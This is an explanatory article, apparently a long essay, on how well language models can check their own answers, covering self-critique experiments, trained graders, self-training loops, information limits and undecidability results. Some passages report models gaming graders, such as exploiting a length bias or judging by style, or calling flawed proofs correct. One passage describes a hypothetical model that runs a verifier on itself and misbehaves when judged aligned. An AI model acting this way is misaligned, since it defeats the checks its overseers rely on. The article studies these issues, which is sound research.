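Extra reasoning can improve a model's answers even when it starts from an irrelevant suggestion. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models a problem and a suggested answer, and told them to check the answer before solving the problem. The suggestion was "1" for every mathematics problem and a random option for every multiple-choice question, so it gave no information about the right answer. Eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters did better this way than when told only to think step by step.

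Their example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. A model that first tests a price of $1 for the ball has to write that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3. Its written steps then use both conditions, which only a price of 5 cents satisfies.

The gains were much larger on two sets of mathematics problems than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This would be expected if the method only helps a model to compute, because science questions also depend on facts that the prompt does not supply. Checking first made the responses 22% to 46% longer, so the extra length may explain part of the improvement. With Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's newest models, the method removed about 30% of the errors on GPQA and raised the score to 94.9%, a gain of about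 four questions out of 198.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

If checking is easier than solving, a model that often fails to solve a puzzle might still recognise a solution, and could keep trying until it found one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with a version of GPT-4 from 2023 on four kinds of puzzle that a short program can check:

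- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. From 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- In graph colouring, the player gives each point of a network one of a few colours, so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, the player lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the moves and conditions.

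GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in a separate request. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound checker (an ordinary program) gave the verdicts instead. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program checks, GPT-4 gets the original question each time |
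| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism and no record of its earlier attempts. It answered the same question up to 15 times, and the program picked out a correct solution if there was one. This kept most of the gain, and with 25 attempts it beat every kind of criticism except in Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 87 problems when told its first error, but only 72 when asked the same question 25 times. This conflicts with Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the criticism matters little.

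The checking program worked from the same puzzle and proposed solution that GPT-4 had, but it performed a computation that GPT-4 did not perform reliably. By Shannon's measure, the program's verdict added no new information, because the puzzle and the solution already determined it.

A separate test measured how well GPT-4 assessed proposed solutions to graph colouring problems. It judged 72.4% of them correctly, but a checker that rejected everything would have judged 76.4% correctly. GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings, and it accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong ones (6.5%) than of the right ones (4.2%). Its verdicts were useless, although checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection.

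GPT-4 did much better in the Game of 24, accepting 79% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A checker with these rates still doesn't help much when correct solutions are rare. If 5% of first attempts are right, then for every 100 attempts it accepts about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones. GPT-4 also sometimes calculated the right value and still rejected the solution. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

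Stechly and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply to language models in general. If a model mostly retrieves something similar from its training text, it doesn't matter that checking takes fewer steps than solving, because the model isn't carrying out the steps. That was a reasonable explanation of GPT-4's behavior in 2023, but it is much less plausible now.

### Checking a plan one move at a time

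*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result from self-criticism in Blocksworld, using models from October 2024. On problems with three to five blocks, self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The models did this without an outside program to check whether their plans were right.

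The important change was to the request for criticism, which listed each move's conditions and effects and told the model to go through the plan in order, check the conditions for each move and write down the resulting arrangement. Suppose block C sits on block A and the plan begins by picking up A. A model that has written "C is on A" can easily compare that with the rule that only an uncovered block can be picked up. Without the written arrangement, it would have to work out every position in the plan at once. In Xu and colleagues' terms, writing out the steps raises the usable information without adding anything about the problem.

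Taking a majority vote over five criticisms brought the results close to those of a run in which a program gave the verdicts. Some Blocksworld runs had indirect outside help, because the researchers used a checking program to verify the verdicts in the sample criticisms they put in the prompt. The method also needs a capable model. Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, improved a little on delivery-planning problems but not in Blocksworld.

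Newer models can also produce the plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. PlanBench, a standard test in GPT-4's time, stops at five blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the new problems without tools, compared with 234 for the best of three specialised planning programs. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

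The model recognised some of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues used a program to check the plans and did not ask the models to judge them. Still, a model can hardly write a valid plan of several hundred moves without tracking what each move changes, and checking a plan mostly consists of the same tracking.

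The specialised programs usually need only seconds on a single processor, and they don't misjudge whether a move is legal. There is therefore still a good case for using them as checkers, even if language models can plan.

### Recognising a cycle without being able to find one

A model can also learn to check solutions that it cannot produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this with Hamiltonian cycles in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along a network's connections that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route means looking up each step in the list of connections, but nobody knows a quick way to find such a route in every network that has one.

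The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on networks paired with one valid route and one invalid ordering of the points. They scored a route by how much training had changed its probability:

score = β · ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a fixed positive number. Training raised the score of each valid route relative to the invalid one. On new networks the valid route got the higher score 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same model had to write a route, it did not produce a single valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

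Their theorem explains how this can happen. Training can separate valid routes from invalid ones by a margin of δ without multiplying the probability of a valid route by more than e^(δ/β). Suppose a valid route starts with a probability of one in a billion, and training makes valid routes a hundred times as likely while leaving invalid ones about as likely as before. The score then separates valid from invalid routes perfectly, but the model would still write that valid route only once in ten million attempts.

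This task is narrower than judging one's own work. The score ranks one route against another, and computing it requires both the original model and the trained one. The skill also would not have helped Pythia solve the puzzle by trial and error, because a good checker would have rejected every route it wrote. Self-checking can raise the number of correct answers only if the generator sometimes produces one. Otherwise it can only prevent the system from presenting a wrong answer as right.

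### Training a model to judge its own answers

Pythia learned to judge routes because it was trained to, and a program could check which routes were valid. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, applied the same idea to a model's own answers in mathematics. In each round of training, the model wrote eight answers to each question. A simple program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing its final result with the one in the dataset. The researchers dropped the questions that the model never got right and chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then saw a question with one of its answers and received a reward only for a verdict that matched the label, not for solving the question.

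They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 this way, and trained other copies to solve the problems in the usual way. The solving columns give average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the judging columns give the accuracy of verdicts on a different model's solutions.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
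| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. A likely reason is that the surest way to judge a final answer is to solve the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards correct solutions. The models trained to judge also gave shorter answers, by about three quarters for the largest model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average for the smallest and largest models.

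Chen and colleagues emphasise the reverse finding, that learning to solve does not teach a model to judge. Results from the two smaller models support this, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training to judge. It is hard to tell from three small models whether this difference disappears as models grow.

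*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in networks with only 1 to 16 million parameters. Learning to check steps generally improved the networks' solutions, even when they did no checking while solving. It failed when the checks didn't suit the network's size, for instance when the smallest network had to learn detailed checks.

The labels in Chen and colleagues' experiment came from reference answers that the model never saw. Training therefore used an external signal, and its effects remained in the weights when the model later judged an answer on its own. But the signal covered only the final result, so an answer that reached the right number through a mistake counted as correct.

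### A grader of proofs and a check on the grader

A proof has no final number to compare with a reference, so its label has to come from somebody who reads it. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They trained a grader to analyze a proof in writing and score it. The grader's reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

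Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof the right score receives full credit even if the error it describes does not exist. The team therefore had experts score the grader's analyses as well, and used those scores to train a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors an analysis describes are real and justify the proof's score. Multiplying the meta-verifier's score into the first grader's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the proof scores. However, the 0.96 is the meta-verifier's own rating, which the first grader had been trained to raise.

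The model that writes the proofs came next. Without special training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues made it write an evaluation after each proof, and gave it a reward of

0.76 × (the grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the score for the evaluation).

The evaluation's score depends on how closely the model's verdict matches the grader's and on whether its stated reasons hold up. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation scores 1. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect scores 0, but the same proof with its faults correctly described scores 0.24, so a model that can't find a proof still does better by reporting the faults. These scores all depend on the grader's assessment of the proof, so if the grader misses an error, the model gets the full reward for missing it too.

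As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to find the errors. In the last two rounds of training, the system produced all the labels itself. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof was labelled correct. The paper reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but an error that the grader never noticed would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct. The next case covers the risks of training on such labels.

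In competition, the final model both wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. It assessed its own work much better than GPT-4 did in the Game of 24, but this required expert labels, a second grader and a great deal of computing.

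*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the method to image checkers. When a checker rejects an image, a separate model scores whether the fault it reported is present.

### Proof checking in 2026

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the leading models of mid-2026 judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Mathematicians had judged the same proofs. The researchers had picked proofs on which an automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts, so these are harder to judge than typical ones.

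| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The last column is lower because a model sometimes rejects a flawed proof but points to the wrong flaw. GPT-5.5 rarely left gaps or made faulty inferences in its own proofs, yet it accepted many proofs by others that had these flaws.

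On the problems used in both the proving and the checking tests, a model's skill at proving hardly predicted its overall skill at checking (rank correlation 0.21 across eleven models). Better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs (0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), and these trends partly offset each other in the overall figure. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, for instance about steps that mathematicians usually leave out. The prompt determines the factors of 8051, but it may not determine how much detail a proof needs, which is a matter of convention. A grader therefore also has to learn the standard that the proof's readers apply.

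A model can learn that standard from expert judgements. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on about 2,000 such judgements and about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the trained grader accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the comparison favours the trained grader, which may do less well on new problems.

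The grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. A single reading let through 23% of the flawed proofs, and eight readings let through 15%. If the readings had been independent, almost none of the flawed proofs and only 19% of the valid ones would have passed all eight. The eight verdicts are nearly copies of one another, as they would be for a checker with a blind spot.

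Labels can also come from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean's language. They marked any step Lean rejected, and all later steps, as wrong, after a second model had tried to filter out rejections caused only by syntax. They then trained small checkers on the prose alone and measured the share of 200 new proofs in which each checker labelled every step correctly.

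| Checker | Every step labelled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only to solve problems | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on step labels from people | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on step labels from Lean | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% |

The second row supports Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to solve problems does not teach small models to judge solutions. The small checker trained with Lean comes close to the much larger models on these proofs, but the proofs resemble its training data. On human-graded solutions to Olympiad problems, its accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions was 66.4%, compared with 85.4% for Fable 5.1 and 50% for guessing.

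In one set of runs, four commercial models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5) all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their errors were independent and occurred at their usual rates, we would expect fewer than one shared error. The models may share a blind spot, but the reference labels may also be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Opus 5 review 60 steps sampled from those marked as mathematical errors, without showing it the labels, and it judged 26 to be sound. They attribute most of these to correct steps whose translation into Lean had failed.

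## Models trained on data they have graded themselves

In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek's proof-writing system learned from proofs it had written and labelled itself. Other systems train this way from the start. A model writes examples, judges them, trains on the ones it accepts, and repeats this with its new weights. A wrong verdict in this loop also changes the weights and so affects later verdicts, whereas a wrong verdict from a model that criticises its own answer without training affects only that answer.

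In a method called R-Zero, one copy of a language model, the questioner, writes questions. Another copy, the solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The questioner gets the most reward when about half of the answers match the label, so it learns to write questions of medium difficulty. The solver then gets a reward for each new answer that matches the label, without being told whether the label is correct.

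In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tracked its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to fall in round 9.

Voting can explain the early rise in accuracy without any new information. Suppose the model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. The majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time, so training on the majority answer helps. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. For example, a model that usually gives Chicago, wrongly, as Obama's birthplace would learn to give it every time. Accuracy can therefore rise only to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

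### The data-processing argument

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that such a loop cannot gain information about its target. Let X be what the model should learn, Zₜ its weights after t rounds, and Dₜ the data it then writes and accepts. If nothing else enters the loop, these form a Markov chain:

X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁

The judge does not appear separately because it runs on the same weights, so its verdicts are part of the step from Zₜ to Dₜ. The data-processing inequality then gives

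I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ).

As with any new input, an outside signal S that influences the training raises this limit by whatever it reveals about X beyond what the weights already contain:

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

Li and colleagues add that limited samples and imperfect training lose information in practice, so performance degrades from round to round. The inequality does not imply this decline, because it concerns mutual information rather than accuracy, and weights can contain information that the model rarely uses. R-Zero's accuracy, for example, rose for four rounds. The inequality also does not limit how well a model can learn to compute a fixed answer, such as the factors of 8051.

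Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a model trained only to imitate its own outputs can at best copy itself exactly. With a finite sample, the copy also loses variety, which they measure by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each round draws N outputs and copies their frequencies, this chance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N on average. With 100 outputs per round, only about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 rounds. Zenil and colleagues do not claim that this describes neural training in general, and selecting the better outputs would change the result.

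### How outside information gets in

Few real pipelines are fully closed. The most obvious outside input is fresh data, and surprisingly little of it can be enough to correct a model's errors. In a simple setting that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each round mixes some of the true distribution into the model's own. If the share of true data falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the model's original error still shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the error never falls below half its original size.

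Running code is another way for outside information to enter the training data. If people wrote the tests, a pass or a failure gives some information about what they wanted. When the model wrote both the program and the tests, running them only shows the consequences of what it wrote, though the model may not have been able to work those out reliably on its own.

Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an outside signal. This is right for a single round, because a frozen copy of the first model may contain information that the current weights have lost. But such a copy can't raise the limit on information about X for the whole run. If everything in the loop comes from the first weights Z₀ and random sampling, then X → Z₀ → Zₜ is a Markov chain for every t, so I(X;Zₜ) never exceeds I(X;Z₀). To raise that limit, the grader must have information about X that the first model lacked.

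In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the grader has source material that the solver is not given. One copy of a model reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task about it. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme from the same article. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs, and the frozen copy then grades its answer. The authors call the method data-free because people write none of the tasks or marking schemes, but the articles are data that bring in outside information.

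The table gives average scores on eight tests of open-ended work such as research reports and planning. The last column gives the scores after training on about 9,000 curated tasks with the same kind of frozen grader.

| Model | Before training | After one round | After three rounds | Curated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
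| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Some of the first round's gain came from learning the format for multi-step search, so the later rounds are better evidence of real improvement. The facts in the marking schemes seem to matter. When a smaller model wrote the schemes, it often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass. The average score dropped by 2.8 points. Using a grader of a different size changed the average by only 0.7 points.

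Access to outside information is not enough if the model can earn its reward without using it. The grader gave higher scores to long answers, and when Kwan and colleagues removed a penalty for length, Qwen3-8B ended at 32.8, below its starting score. It also ended below that score, at 37.4, when they removed a check that the tasks were clear and concerned the article. Li and colleagues describe a similar failure in a judge they trained on correct and incorrect solutions. All the correct solutions happened to come from Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from a terser model. The judge learned to recognise length and style, though its written reasoning still appeared to be about mathematics.

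### A judge that came to reject almost everything

Li and colleagues also report that a judge drifted when it trained on its own verdicts. The judge decided whether a reply met requirements such as being concise or following a format. In one version, it had to infer the requirements from the conversation. The researchers trained it for several rounds on its own earlier output, while the replies it assessed stayed the same. It accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them, though its criticisms looked plausible in every round.

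A small bias could produce this drift. If each new judge rejected a tenth of the replies that the previous one accepted, a judge that started by accepting 60% would accept about 7% after 20 rounds. By then its verdicts would carry little information about which replies were good. Li and colleagues present the drift as a prediction of the data-processing inequality, but the inequality doesn't predict its direction, since a judge that came to accept everything would be just as uninformative. The example comes from unfinished work and is reported without acceptance rates or sample sizes, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how common it is.

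Random errors seem to do less harm than a steady bias. In another project, Li and colleagues gave a judge the requirements and had it assess 1,000 replies 16 times each. Only 24% of the replies got the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. They report that training with this judge still worked well, probably because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a bias adds up.

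### Closed and open searches for a hidden rule

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops using a small program search with no language model. They chose 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. The learner saw eight bits of a sequence and picked a rule that fitted them. It then added one bit to its evidence and picked again, 14 times in all.

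| Source of each added bit | Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation | Rules recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learner's own current rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true value where the leading candidates disagree most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

Guessing would get about 50% of the bits right, and the closed learner's accuracy barely changed. Yet in all three conditions the chosen rule agreed with every bit the learner had accepted, so that agreement alone could not distinguish the failed search from the successful ones.

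The closed learner was bound to fail, because a rule's predictions are always consistent with that rule. Eight bits can form only 256 patterns, so on average about 44 of the 11,250 rules share each pattern, and no computation on those eight bits can identify the true rule among them. Each true bit can at best halve the candidates, so identifying one rule out of 44 should take five or six well-chosen bits. The search that chose its own questions needed 5.04 on average.

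In a companion experiment, the learner always received 16 bits but searched through longer and longer programs. With the largest search, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy on the next 64 bits, compared with 54.4% for a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits. The comparison favours the search, because its list of candidates included the true rule. Even with this advantage, averaging recovered the exact sequence for only 8 of the 48 rules, because more computing could extract more from the 16 bits but could not replace the missing ones.

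### AlphaZero and the limits of Shannon's measure

The strongest objection to the data-processing argument comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It started with random weights and the rules, used no human games, and became stronger than any person. The rules and the training method fit in a short program. By Shannon's measure, running that program adds almost no information, so the trained weights should contain hardly more information than the program does. But they take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions.

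*From Entropy to Epiplexity* resolves the puzzle by limiting the observer's computing power. AlphaZero's weights are very useful to any observer with such a limit. An observer without one would not need them, because it could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone.

The paper defines epiplexity using programs that assign probabilities to data. Take some random data X and a time limit T. Among the programs P that run within the limit, find the one that minimises

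|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this observer. Usable information, by contrast, depends on how well an observer can predict, not on how much structure it must learn to do so.

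The paper illustrates the difference with rows of 64 cells, each black or white. A simple rule updates each cell based on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours, and the researchers applied the rule 48 times. They then trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the result was effectively random for them. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and in each case the first row fully determines the last.

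In a related test with rule 54, the models' epiplexity rose with more computing and then abruptly dropped. Before the drop, the models had to learn which patterns travel across the row and what happens when they collide. With more computing, they could simulate the rule step by step, which takes a much shorter program. Learning the patterns is a shortcut, like chess strategy for players who can't search every possible game.

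Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether it is true or useful. If somebody mistyped one rule of chess, AlphaZero might learn just as much structure, but about the wrong game. Self-play also doesn't always keep producing more structure. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimated the epiplexity of coding tasks that a model set for itself. Over repeated rounds, epiplexity fluctuated instead of rising, the model became worse at solving the tasks, and the tasks converged on a few patterns. The runs were small, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not yet widely validated the measure.

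Wang and colleagues use a simpler warning sign. After each round, they train a small model on that round's data and test how much worse it predicts the next round's data. In the R-Zero run, this difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to fall. They propose stopping when the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. A large difference is less informative, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

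### Whether the rules of a game are an outside signal

Zenil and colleagues say that AlphaZero's loop was never closed, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the network does. The answer from Li and colleagues' formula depends on the choice of X. If X is the best move in a given chess position, the rules settle it, so there is no uncertainty about X and every term in the formula is zero. If X is instead which of many possible games the network is playing, a network with random weights has no information about X, and each game's result provides some. But all the results together can provide no more information about X than a full statement of the rules, which takes a few pages.

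So the rules are an outside signal for the network, but a small one. Nearly all of AlphaZero's skill came from computing their consequences.

The score of a finished game is always right, so if a game-playing network rates a position as winning and then loses from it, the loss corrects the rating. R-Zero has no such correction because its labels come from the solver. If the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the label.

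### What a closed loop can learn

A closed loop can learn what follows from information it already has, provided that some step in the loop derives the consequences reliably. It can learn to play chess well if the rules are built in. If it has a slow procedure for multiplying, it can practise on numbers it has never seen and check its quick answers against that procedure. It may also get better at recalling facts that its weights contain but that it seldom produces, as long as it recognises them better than it recalls them.

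A model trained on data it has graded itself cannot learn a fact that is independent of all the information it already has. The model with no information about the burst pipe could generate, answer and grade a million questions about the library without learning that the doors were locked. It might become much more confident, since it would be training on its own grades.

Many tasks need both kinds of learning. A model that designs drugs could work out a lot of chemistry from what it already knows, but it would need a trial to find out whether patients recover.

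## Programs asked to certify themselves

Some authors argue that logic alone prevents a system from verifying itself, however much information and computing power it has. Most of their arguments use a version of the same simple trap.

Suppose a program must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, its answer is not no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it should have answered yes. Access to its own code does not help. An onlooker can answer correctly by waiting for the program's answer and reversing it.

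In 1936, Alan Turing used the same trap to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could then write a program D that works as follows:

1. D runs the checker on D's own code.
2. If the verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.

Either verdict is wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. D can get its own code because a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own text.

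### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on how a program behaves, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that, for any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

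One semantic property of a program is that it never prints a certain password. For any checker of this property, somebody can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints the password if the verdict is "safe", and prints nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The checker is wrong about this program either way. The length of a program's code is not a semantic property, and a checker can measure it.

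The theorem applies only to procedures that must give a correct verdict on every one of infinitely many programs. It does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs, or one that never errs but sometimes abstains. It also does not make any particular program uncheckable. One of the two verdicts is right for each program, so a checker that always outputs that verdict gets that program right, though nobody would have a reason to believe it.

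It also has little bearing on most of the checks in the earlier cases, which concerned a single answer, plan or proof. It matters when the output is a program and the question is what that program would do on every possible input.

### How this differs from missing information

A program's code determines how it will behave on any given input, so the data-processing inequality sets no limit here, just as it sets none on factoring 8051. Program behaviour is, however, the extreme case of information that is present but hard to compute. Anyone can factor a number by trying every smaller one, and can calculate beforehand the longest that could take. No such calculation is possible for programs in general. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing the password may still print it on the next. If we could always calculate how long to wait, we could check whether any program prints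 the password by running it for that long, but Rice's theorem rules out such a checker.

The question about the program's own answer also differs from missing information because the program's verdict determines the property, whereas the data-processing inequality assumes that the property is fixed before the checker starts. A program that sometimes answers yes and sometimes no is wrong every time, yet its answers carry full information about the property, so the onlooker can get the right answer by reversing them. The program can't do the same, because reversing its answer also changes which answer is right.

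### Moving the checker outside

Rice's theorem applies to every procedure, including a checker that runs on a separate machine. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that contains a copy of an outside verifier. The model runs the verifier on its own code and, if the verdict is "aligned", gives a bad output for at least one input.

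A second verifier might well be right about this model, so separation can help in a particular case. But somebody could write another model that contradicts the second verifier in the same way.

A real program can use this trick only if it has a copy of the verifier and enough computing power to run it. Melo and colleagues note that establishing a property of one finite computer generally takes a much bigger one. A large enough checker could in principle be right about every program below a certain size, for example by storing a table of the correct verdicts, though filling in the table would be difficult in practice. The program that contradicts the checker would have to be larger, because it contains the checker.

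### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

Allowing a system to abstain does not remove the trap entirely. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may output "don't know".
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, for every problem that a person can solve with a proof, it has some chance of solving it too.

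They prove that no system can be all three. Let A be the system, and let G be a program that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A outputs "always stops", and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, it cannot output "always stops", because G would then loop. So A outputs something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops, but A cannot output that conclusion without making it false. (This version assumes that A itself always finishes. Their full proof does not.)

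Two extensions rule out possible ways around this result. The first asks only whether a program stops within T steps. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not, yet A must output "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. The result therefore doesn't depend on unlimited time or memory. The second extension lets A answer at random, provided that the frequency with which it outputs "stops" is within 0.25 of the probability that the program stops. A program can then run A many times on its own code and estimate whether that frequency is above one half. It runs forever if so and stops otherwise. A has to abstain on this program every time, although the program stops with a probability of at least 99%.

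This does not show that people can do something that machines cannot. Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could prove the same thing about G, and a person who has to predict their own next answer has the same problem. The human proof also assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if A is not. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A single exception is enough to fail their very demanding definition of human-level reasoning. Training a new version of A to handle G would remove that exception, but the new version would have its own.

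### Rules with ambiguous terms

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves a limit on speed rather than on what is possible. A system has to follow written principles that contain ambiguous terms. Each term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations of them. The problem is to decide whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

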